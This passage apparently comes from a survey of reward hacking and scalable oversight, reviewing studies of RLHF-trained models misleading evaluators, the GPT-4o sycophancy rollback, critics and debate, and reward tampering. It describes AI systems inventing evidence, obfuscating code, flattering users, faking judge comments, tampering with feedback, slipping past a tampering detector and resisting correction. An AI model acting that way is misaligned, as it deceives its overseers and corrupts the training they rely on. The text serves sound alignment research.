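Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested evaluators who had all the information they needed but little time. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, recruited online and experienced in reading and question-answering, had access to the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Most of what an evaluator knew about the passage therefore probably came from a partial reading and the model's argument.

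In the other task, a model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to judge whether it was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had correct answers for both tasks, so they could measure the evaluators' mistakes before and after RLHF.

The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments, and once with a reward model fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave reward for programs that passed the two easiest tests in the official set.

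| Training reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' overall error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators approved more of the models' work because they accepted more incorrect work. In the first case, their judgments were wrong more than half the time.

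The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely more on testing. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

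People's approval rose too, which suggests that training exploited weaknesses the reward model shared with them, not only flaws of its own. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for matching the correct answers, correctness improved and the model's errors misled people far less often. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes, since they spent slightly longer on the trained programming model's work than on the untrained one's (558 seconds against 540). Error rates also rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the case.

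A confident wrong answer is not always a hack. But if the evaluators missed hacks as often as they accepted wrong answers, their miss rate in both question-answering cases would have risen past 52.5%, the level above which hacking was worthwhile for the agent in the earlier hard-bug example.

Both models in the experiment had about 7 billion parameters, and systems in 2026 are far more capable, so the percentages should not be read as current rates. More capable systems might make fewer errors, but those errors might be harder to find. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so their results do not show how much of the evidence evaluators lacked time to examine and how much they could not have interpreted even with more time.

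### Approval before the consequences

The overseer that Lang and colleagues study is uncertain about what the agent has done. A person rating advice is often unsure what will happen if someone acts on it, even after reading every word. An agent can then gain approval through sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them when it should not.

This happened publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

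The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, since someone who hears that a rash plan is brilliant may well approve on the spot. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

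The tests before release had much the same weakness as the reward. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but the measures of success included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly wrong, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results from users.

This account comes from OpenAI, which calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of user ratings from the effects of the other changes, so the episode does not prove that ratings alone caused the sycophancy. It shows that a model can win users' immediate approval while behaving in ways that its developer considers bad for them. A separate danger is that an agent might change what users want or believe to make them easier to please.

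### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

One way to make feedback less dependent on predictions is to collect it later. OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but real outcomes can take months, and letting people suffer the effects of bad advice is a poor way to train a model. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the outcomes instead. Their method has four steps:

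1. A user asks the chatbot for advice.
2. The user, real or simulated, decides what to do.
3. A separate prediction, usually from another language model, determines what happens as a result.
4. The evaluator sees the outcome and then rates the conversation.

Under ordinary RLHF, the chatbot can raise its rating by making the user too optimistic. In this method, the simulator predicts the outcome without relying on what the chatbot said. A false promise may still persuade the user to buy something, but it cannot make the product better in the simulation, so the evaluator finds out that the promise was false.

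Liang and colleagues also prove that, for an evaluator who follows the logistic formula, seeing enough of the future brings the feedback arbitrarily close to feedback based on every consequence. The maximum effect of the unseen steps shrinks geometrically as the simulation gets longer. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, these steps can change the difference between two outcomes by at most 9 if the simulation shows no further steps, about 1.1 if it shows 20, and about 0.05 if it shows 50.

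They tested the method on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot knows the features of three products that the customer can't see. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

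A language model played both the customers and the evaluators during training. For one chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' average score fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcome lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the average score to 0.18. Training with a less accurate simulator, which used the chatbot's own small model, still raised the average score to 0.12.

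Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots with 200 people. Participants rated the conversation after making their decision, and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
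| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so developers relying on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Training on simulated outcomes also helped outside shopping. On one set of tests for false or invented statements, average accuracy was 44% for the original model, 43% after training on immediate ratings and 50% after training on simulated outcomes.

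In the human study, the second chatbot served people better, but the feedback used to train it came from a language model. The shopping task is also unusually easy to simulate, because a product either meets the requirement or doesn't. Liang and colleagues note that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

Keeping the simulator separate from the conversation removes the reward for empty promises, but the chatbot can still learn to exploit the simulator's systematic errors. If the simulator always predicts that cheap laptops will last ten years, the chatbot will learn to recommend them, and the evaluator will approve.

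An overseer also can't always tell from outcomes what the agent did. In the installation example, a simulated user who tried to run CUDA would find it missing whether the agent had hidden a failed installation or never tried to install it. The overseer could detect the hidden failure from the simulation only if the failed attempt had caused damage that showed up later. To discourage concealment itself, the overseer still needs to see the commands the agent ran.

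## Whether the overseer can know enough to recognise a hack

An overseer can read every command an agent ran and still not know that one of them was a hack. For example, a coding agent asked to speed up a program might replace a slow calculation with a shortcut that gives wrong results on rare inputs. The change is in the transcript, but it looks like an improvement to anyone who doesn't know about those inputs.

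An overseer may not know enough to recognise a hack, which Paul Christiano called the informed oversight problem. In his example, the overseer wants an AI to produce original art, and the AI could copy an obscure picture instead. Examining the copy more closely doesn't help, because the fault is in where it came from. Being more capable than the agent doesn't help either if the overseer has never seen the source.

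### When a rating is good enough

Jessica Taylor stated the problem more formally in 2016, in Arbital's *Informed oversight*. An agent A produces an action *y*, whose real value is *U*(*y*), and an overseer gives it the rating *B*(*y*). From the agent's point of view, maximising the rating is the same as maximising the value if the rating is an efficient estimate relative to the agent. This means that nothing the agent knows would predict the direction of the overseer's error:

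$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[B(y) - U(y) \mid \text{what A knows}\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every action } y$$

An overseer can be right on average and still fail this test. Suppose a good-looking original is worth 1, a copy −1 and a poor original 0. The overseer knows that half of all good-looking pictures are copies but cannot tell which ones, so it rates every good-looking picture 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. That rating is unbiased given what the overseer knows, but the agent knows which pictures are copies, and given that knowledge the rating is 1 too high for each copy and 1 too low for each good-looking original.

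With those ratings, training doesn't favour originals. The result is worse if the overseer thinks only a quarter of good-looking pictures are copies and rates every good-looking picture 0.5. If one honest attempt in five looks good, honest attempts average 0.1 and copies get 0.5, so training reinforces copying.

The efficiency condition is sufficient for good incentives, but premise 2 only requires the overseer to know enough to rank each hack below the honest alternative. An overseer can do this even if it undervalues a careful diagnosis in a way the agent could predict. Refusing to approve anything hard to understand would be safer, but would also discourage good work whose merits are hard to see.

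### Recognising a hack and finding it

Two of Taylor's examples show when an agent will supply knowledge the overseer lacks. In one, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and gives the overseer only part of its grid. The overseer can also solve the puzzle, but it finds different solutions and can't tell whether the agent's partial grid can be completed. The agent gains by showing its full solution, which lets the overseer check.

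In the other example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. Without a way to detect such messages, the overseer has to give every picture the same score. The agent has no short proof that a picture is clean. It could prove that a picture contains a message, but that would lower its rating. With most hacks, the evidence the overseer needs similarly counts against the agent's own work. A commenter on the Arbital page asks how to elicit these negative arguments.

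An overseer may therefore recognise a hack when someone points it out but never find it unaided. Any programmer would understand a line that overwrites a test file, but might not notice it among 10,000 others. Premise 2 concerns the rating the overseer actually gives, so being able to recognise a hack is enough only if someone reliably points it out. The overseer also needs to reject mistaken accusations, because accepting them would reduce the reward for honest work.

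Finding faults can also be much easier than doing the work. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as a reference to check the answers and critiques of eight weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 15.7% of questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with the verdict in 95.3% of its critiques. Across all eight models, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, while agreement on critiques stayed between 88% and 96%. These figures measure agreement with another model, and if errors are rare, a critic can miss many of them and still have a high agreement rate. The critics also did not face answers that training had optimised to get past them.

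### Getting the agent to reveal what it knows

One proposal is to show the overseer the agent's reasoning as well as its action. If the overseer could use all the information in that reasoning, the rating could become an efficient estimate. Taylor objected that the overseer would have to understand how the agent's mind works. Current language models write out much of their reasoning in words, which makes that understanding easier if the words reflect what determines the action.

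A hack does not have to appear in the policy's reasoning. A policy can pick up a habit that happens to exploit one of the overseer's blind spots, and an overseer who searched its reasoning for a plan to deceive would find none.

Christiano suggested having the agent explain its action and rewarding it with the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. The two parts of the reward can conflict. Suppose a copied picture gets a rating of 1 if the overseer doesn't know its source and −1 otherwise, and a good explanation adds 0.5. An agent that copies gets −0.5 if it admits this and 1 if it says nothing. With a bonus above 2 for the explanation, it would score higher by admitting the copying, but a bonus that large would also encourage it to choose actions because they leave a lot to explain.

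William Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* proposes a way around the conflict. The overseer rates each action before reading its explanation but remembers all earlier explanations, and gives the bonus only for new information. The first copy then earns 1.5 with a confession and 1 without. Once the agent has confessed, the overseer knows the trick, so another copy of the same kind earns −1 and no bonus. Each attempt is a separate episode, so the agent has no incentive to withhold an explanation to protect its later ratings.

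The scheme works only if an explanation teaches the overseer about a whole class of hacks. An agent that copies pictures, for example, would need to name the archive it copies from, so that the overseer knows where to look next time, and not just the source of one picture. Saunders also points out that rewarding each type of explanation only once makes explaining hard to learn. An agent may be able to carry out a deceptive strategy well before it can explain it, and until then the overseer would have no way to detect the deception.

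A related proposal, Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, relies on chance. It assumes that the designers can describe a set of possible advice that always contains at least one piece that would reveal what the agent is hiding. For the copied picture, the set might be an archive known to include the original. If the archive holds 1,000 pictures and the overseer compares the agent's work with one chosen at random, 99.9% of copies go undetected. By the break-even formula, a copy that earns 1 when undetected has a negative average reward only if the penalty exceeds 999. Saunders also has to assume that the agent models this reward correctly, because a policy that learns only from its own attempts could copy hundreds of pictures, and be rewarded for each, before it was first penalised.

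*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* would instead reward the agent for varied output. The agent would then have to spread its attempts over all the solutions that look good, rather than settling on one that happens to be bad. This helps if bad solutions are rare among those that look good. One objection in the discussion of the proposal is that they may be more common, because a good plan can be right in only a few ways, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step can vary freely in the other steps.

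### Building a stronger overseer from weaker agents

The overseer could also become more capable along with the agent. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* starts from the idea that a weak agent, given a long time to think, can oversee one slightly smarter than itself. The new agent can then help oversee the next. Hugh, the overseer, consults a copy of Arthur, the agent, before rating an action. Hugh oversees that copy too, and can consult Arthur again while doing so.

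Asking the overseer, Hugh, to rate every action would be expensive, so the proposal uses a reward model trained on his ratings of a random sample. If a rating made with help from the agent, Arthur, costs as much as 100 actions, rating one action in 100 roughly doubles the cost of running Arthur.

The informed oversight problem applies to each stage of this process. Training has adjusted Arthur's network using a huge number of past attempts, and a slightly weaker agent may not be able to work out what the network learned, even if it thinks for longer. The adviser also learns from Hugh's ratings. If Hugh doesn't notice what the adviser leaves out, training will not correct the omission, and the same gap can carry over to every later overseer that relies on this one.

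### Critics

Designers can also reward a second model for finding faults in the agent's work and reporting them to the overseer. This critic gains nothing by hiding a hack. If it runs on the same network as the agent, it probably has much of the same general knowledge, but it may still be unable to identify which picture the agent copied or what message the agent hid unless it can also see the agent's reasoning.

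*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics with five pairs of language models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution and the weaker one judged whether it was correct. Three pairs worked on 976 programming problems and the other two on 120 visual logic puzzles. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions after hearing only the proposer's defence.

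The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions. A critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs, although one gain shrank to 7 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In those three pairs, the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

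In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, so the judge had little to gain from it. A review of correct verdicts also found that the judges in the successful pairs had nearly always checked the solution themselves. One of the other judges checked it in 82% of cases after hearing only the proposer, but in 31% after also hearing a critic, whose opinion it treated as testimony to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the successful pairs were also the most capable.

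The critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. Successful judges were about as accurate as their critics, who erred mostly by missing wrong solutions. A judge who relies on a critic therefore tends to miss the hacks that the critic misses.

### Debate before human judges

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Each side gains by exposing flaws in the other's case, so in theory the judge hears the arguments against both answers. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct. Recchia and colleagues pointed out that it is hard to give useful help to judges who know that an AI is usually right but sometimes wrong.

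In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology, read a debate or a conversation with a single adviser, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser. The researchers also tested language models as judges.

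| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4b | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people significantly, and the single adviser did not. But the people who read a debate had started below chance, partly because the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants held a false belief about the topic. Accuracy would have risen to 50% even if the debate had only shaken their confidence and left them guessing, so the 7.6 points above 50% are the clearer evidence that it helped. After the debate, 42% of judgements were still wrong, which would be far too many misses to deter hacking on hard tasks without a penalty.

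Combining judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while discussion among judges who had read the debate did not measurably improve it. Of the judges pooled from two of the experiments, 61.3% were right after the debate, but among the 28% who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right. A training process could discard the less confident judgements, but it would then have no feedback on the cases where overseers were unsure.

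Some AI judges became less accurate after reading a debate or hearing a single adviser. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small model, fell from 72.3% to slightly below chance after debates. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with both kinds of help, but only its decline after hearing a single adviser was statistically significant. AI judges did better in an earlier study. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debates about COVID-19 raised human accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. With debate, language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Whether an AI judge benefits from such help seems to depend heavily on the model and the subject, so designers would have to test each combination.

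The way debaters argue can also affect the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote some speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies, and left the opposing side's speeches unchanged. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten speeches, whether or not that side was right.

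The study used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so jargon that hadn't been selected this way would probably have less effect. But training would select speeches in much the same way, over many more rounds. If both sides learned the same tricks, the effect might largely cancel out, but judges would then spend much of each debate reading rhetoric.

### Training against a judge who has help

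These experiments measure judgement on fixed material, whereas in training the policy changes in response to the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied judgement during training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a single Gemini 2.5 Flash model both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise those solutions, with a smaller model as a fixed judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight sampled verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The reward did not depend on the correct answers, so the researchers could use them to measure hacking.

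Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. The solver learned to write comments as if it were the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about equally reliable through most of training, and accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the correct answers provided the reward. Avoiding the collapse matters more than the slightly higher peak, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

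The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected them. Kenton and colleagues describe similar work by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

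When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its answers, the critic invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable but didn't help the normal judge. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique is usually enough if the judge checks it.

Simpler ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions to compare, as RLHF usually does, led to faster hacking than showing it one. Using ready-made critics that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic.

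Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic separately, using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict, possibly because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. A critic may therefore be able to find an error but fail to convince the judge of it.

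## When the agent can change the feedback or the person giving it

Suppose a coding agent overwrites a test file, and an overseer who reads the transcript ranks the attempt last. If the agent can edit the database that stores the rankings, it can move its attempt to first place before the next update. The overseer saw the hack, understood it and judged it correctly, but training reinforces the hack because the update uses the stored ranking. This is tampering, and it breaks premise 3, which requires the updates to depend only on the overseer's ratings.

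### Recorded and true ratings

Uesato and colleagues model the problem by separating the overseer's rating from the number that reaches the learning algorithm. The agent takes an action in state *s*, which leads to a new state *s*′. The overseer rates an action *k*, called the query, which may or may not be the action the agent took. The true rating is δ(*s*, *k*), and the algorithm receives

$$\tilde d = c\bigl(s',\, k,\, \delta(s,k)\bigr)$$

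The corruption function *c* describes any change to the rating before it reaches the algorithm. If nothing interferes, *c* returns the true rating. A corrupt-feedback Markov decision process is a Markov decision process (the usual model of states, actions and rewards) with queries, ratings and a corruption function added.

No method can learn under every possible corruption. If *c* replaced every rating with the number 7, for instance, the record would contain no information about what the overseer thought. Uesato and colleagues therefore analyse a simple kind of corruption, which adds a fixed amount in each state:

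$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

The amount can depend on what the agent did, because that determines *s*′, but not on which action the overseer is rating.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

Ordinary training on approval uses the overseer's rating of the action the agent has just taken. Suppose the agent can either work or press a button that adds 10 to any recorded rating. Working merits a rating of 1 and pressing the button merits 0, but the record shows 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so training reinforces pressing.

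Decoupled approval changes which action the overseer rates:

1. The agent samples an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It samples a second action, the query, from the same policy in the same state. The two samples are independent.
3. The overseer rates the query, and the action from step 1 may corrupt the recorded rating.
4. The algorithm makes the query more or less likely according to the recorded rating.

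With the button, there are four possible records:

| Action carried out | Recorded rating if the query is working | Recorded rating if the query is pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 1 | 0 |
| Presses the button | 11 | 10 |

Ordinary training produces only the 1 in the first row and the 10 in the second, while decoupled training produces all four numbers. If the agent presses the button half the time, the ratings average 6 for queries about working and 5 for queries about pressing. If it presses with probability *p*, the averages are 1 + 10*p* and 10*p*. The average for working is always 1 higher, as in the overseer's true ratings.

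If the agent presses half the time, the policy-gradient formula gives an average update of +2.25 for pressing under ordinary training. Under decoupled training, it gives +0.25 for working and −0.25 for pressing, the same updates that accurate ratings would produce.

The general proof relies on the two samples being independent. Let ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) be the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make *k* more likely. The update is this direction multiplied by the recorded rating, and its average splits into two parts:

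$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[c_{s'}\bigr]\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\bigr]$$

The first part is the average update from accurate ratings. In the second, the corruption depends only on the action carried out and the direction depends only on the query, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages. The average direction is zero, because probabilities sum to 1 and cannot all rise together, so the second part is also zero. In ordinary training, the query is the action carried out, so a large corruption always comes with an update towards the action that caused it.

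This result holds for any policy, including a neural network that uses the same parameters for many behaviours. But decoupling only makes training as good as it would be with the overseer's true ratings. If the true rating of a hack is too high, decoupled training reinforces the hack just as ordinary training does.

The result also applies only to averages, and individual updates can be very noisy. When the agent presses the button half the time, each recorded rating randomly includes either 0 or 10 extra points. It would take about 200 ratings of each action for the 1-point difference between their averages to reach twice its standard error.

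Decoupling also makes the overseer's task harder. While a coding agent runs the test suite, the overseer might have to rate a command to delete a file. The agent never runs that command, so the overseer has to predict what it would have done. The overseer could instead rate each action just before the agent takes it, so that no action could corrupt its own rating. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person at every step, whereas in decoupled approval the overseer can answer later.

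### How pressing can come to look better

Uesato and colleagues also built a decoupled version of Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In the button example, their first version still learned to press the button.

The cause was that the policy changed during training. Suppose the agent presses in 90% of steps during one phase and in 10% during another phase of equal length. Because the queries come from the same policy, their mix changes as well:

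| Phase | Share of queries about pressing | Average recorded rating of pressing | Average recorded rating of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly pressing | 90% | 9 | 10 |
| Mostly working | 10% | 1 | 2 |

Working is rated 1 point higher than pressing the button in each phase. But most ratings of pressing come from the phase when the button inflated all ratings, and most ratings of working come from the other phase. As a result, pressing averages 8.2 over both phases, and working averages 2.8.

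The remedy is to weight each rating in inverse proportion to the probability of its query. Both phases then count equally for both actions, and the averages become 5 for pressing and 6 for working. Uesato and colleagues ran each method 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, Q-learning favoured working over pressing in more than 80% of steps in 98% of runs. Without it, this happened in 15% of runs, and with ordinary approval it never happened.

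The policy-gradient method doesn't need this correction, because it uses each rating once, for the current policy. In the same test, it favoured working at more than 80% of steps in 95% of runs. In the other 5%, the agent started with such a strong preference for pressing that it explored too little to learn otherwise.

### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupling in REALab, a simulated 3D environment in which feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the rating or reward, and the agent can change it by pushing or throwing a block. In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

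| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

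The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reached the same rate.

Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came before decoupling. Tampering fell from 78% to 18% when the researchers replaced rewards with approval and optimised each action for its own rating, ignoring later ratings. Agents trained this way did not seek out the blocks, but threw one if they came across it on the way to an apple. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

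The penalty for detected tampering failed much as other automated evaluators do, through systematic errors. Uesato and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled episodes, and it caught all the tampering by a standard agent that it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the classifier learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval worked without a detector, even though the simulated overseer never penalised tampering.

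That overseer was a neural network already trained on the true rewards, so it could give accurate ratings more consistently and quickly than any person could. Training took roughly 100 million steps. The results average only two training runs per method, although tampering rates varied by less than 3 points between runs for every method except standard reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues don't think the block environment exactly satisfies their assumption about corruption, so the low tampering rates suggest that decoupling can work even when the assumption doesn't fully hold.

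### When corruption depends on the question

The size of departure that is tolerable depends on its form. Suppose the button sets every recorded rating to 10 instead of adding 10. The record then contains no information about the query when the agent presses, but is accurate otherwise. If the agent presses with probability *p*, the average difference shrinks from 1 to 1 − *p*. Working still gets the higher average rating unless the agent always presses, so this form of corruption only slows learning.

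Persuasion can do more damage, because it may change the overseer's opinion of a particular action. Suppose that instead of pressing a button, the agent can tell the overseer that sending persuasive messages is excellent work. The message adds 10 to recorded ratings of messaging and does not change ratings of working. If the agent sends the message with probability *p*, queries about messaging return an average rating of 10*p*, and queries about working return an average of 1.

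- At *p* = 5%, messaging averages 0.5, so decoupled training discourages it.
- At *p* = 20%, messaging averages 2, so decoupled training reinforces it, which raises the average further.

The turning point is 10%, which is the true gap of 1 divided by the increase of 10. Ordinary training would record 10 for messaging at any frequency and reinforce it from the start, so decoupling still protects against persuasion that the policy rarely tries. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the guarantee might survive if the policy seldom takes actions that raise their own ratings, which they call self-aggrandising, but they don't prove it.

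A lasting effect lowers the turning point. If each message influences the next 20 ratings, the agent needs to send one in only about 0.5% of steps to affect 10% of ratings. A button with a lasting effect would not cause this problem, because it would still raise all ratings equally.

Even an independent query may not help with a chatbot, because the action is often the text that the overseer reads. The overseer has to read a persuasive answer to rate it, so the answer can corrupt the rating regardless of which action the agent carried out.

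### Removing the reason to tamper

Decoupled approval changes how trainers collect feedback, whereas *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* compares ways to change the objective that a planning agent optimises. Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Without such a path, the agent has no reason to tamper, though the existence of a path doesn't guarantee that tampering would increase its reward.

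The running example is a grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting a square that represents the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent rewrite it.

| How the agent values a plan | What it does in the grid | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| By whatever reward function is in force at each later moment | Rewrites the function to pay for both rocks and diamonds, and collects both | Tampering pays |
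| By the present function, expecting its later actions to follow any new one | Avoids the user and collects rocks | It resists correction |
| By the present function, planning as if that function will always guide it | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds | It does not prepare for corrections or protect the function from accidents |
| By the intended function, with feedback as evidence about it | Visits the user early, then collects diamonds | Designers must specify correctly how feedback relates to the intended function |
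| By the function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | It may ignore a real correction that would not have occurred under the safe policy |

The second and third designs use the same reward function but differ in whether the agent considers how a change to that function would affect its later actions. An agent that considers this has a reason to preserve the function, even when the function is wrong. The last two designs give the agent a reason to seek information. This is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

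These conclusions depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

All these designs still leave room for an agent to feed its reward function false observations, for instance by taping a picture of a diamond to its camera. Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies:

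- The reward could depend on the full history of actions and observations, which would include the taping. In principle such a reward function exists whenever some fixed plan reliably completes the task, but finding one that does more than prescribe that plan is hard.
- The reward could depend on the agent's own estimate of the state of the world, which has to stay accurate for the agent to plan well. The reward function would then have to interpret that estimate correctly.

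Trainers who hold a reward model fixed during each round of RLHF, as Ibarz and colleagues did, already approximate the third design within that round, because the policy cannot raise its current reward by influencing later comparisons. But this protection does not extend across rounds. If an answer persuades the people who compare it with others, the next reward model will score it highly and training will reinforce it, even if the policy never planned to influence anyone. Freezing the reward model permanently would stop this, but would lead to the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

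Analysing an objective is also different from analysing a training procedure. In the button example, corrected and uncorrected Q-learning received the same kind of feedback but usually learned opposite behaviour. Uesato and colleagues therefore argue that designers have to study the algorithm itself to find out what, if anything, it optimises.

### Changing what a person wants

An assistant trained to satisfy its user might learn to make the user easier to satisfy. The recorded rating would then be unaltered and match what the user really thinks. The corrupt-feedback model can treat this as tampering only if the designers decide whether the user's earlier or later opinion counts as the true rating.

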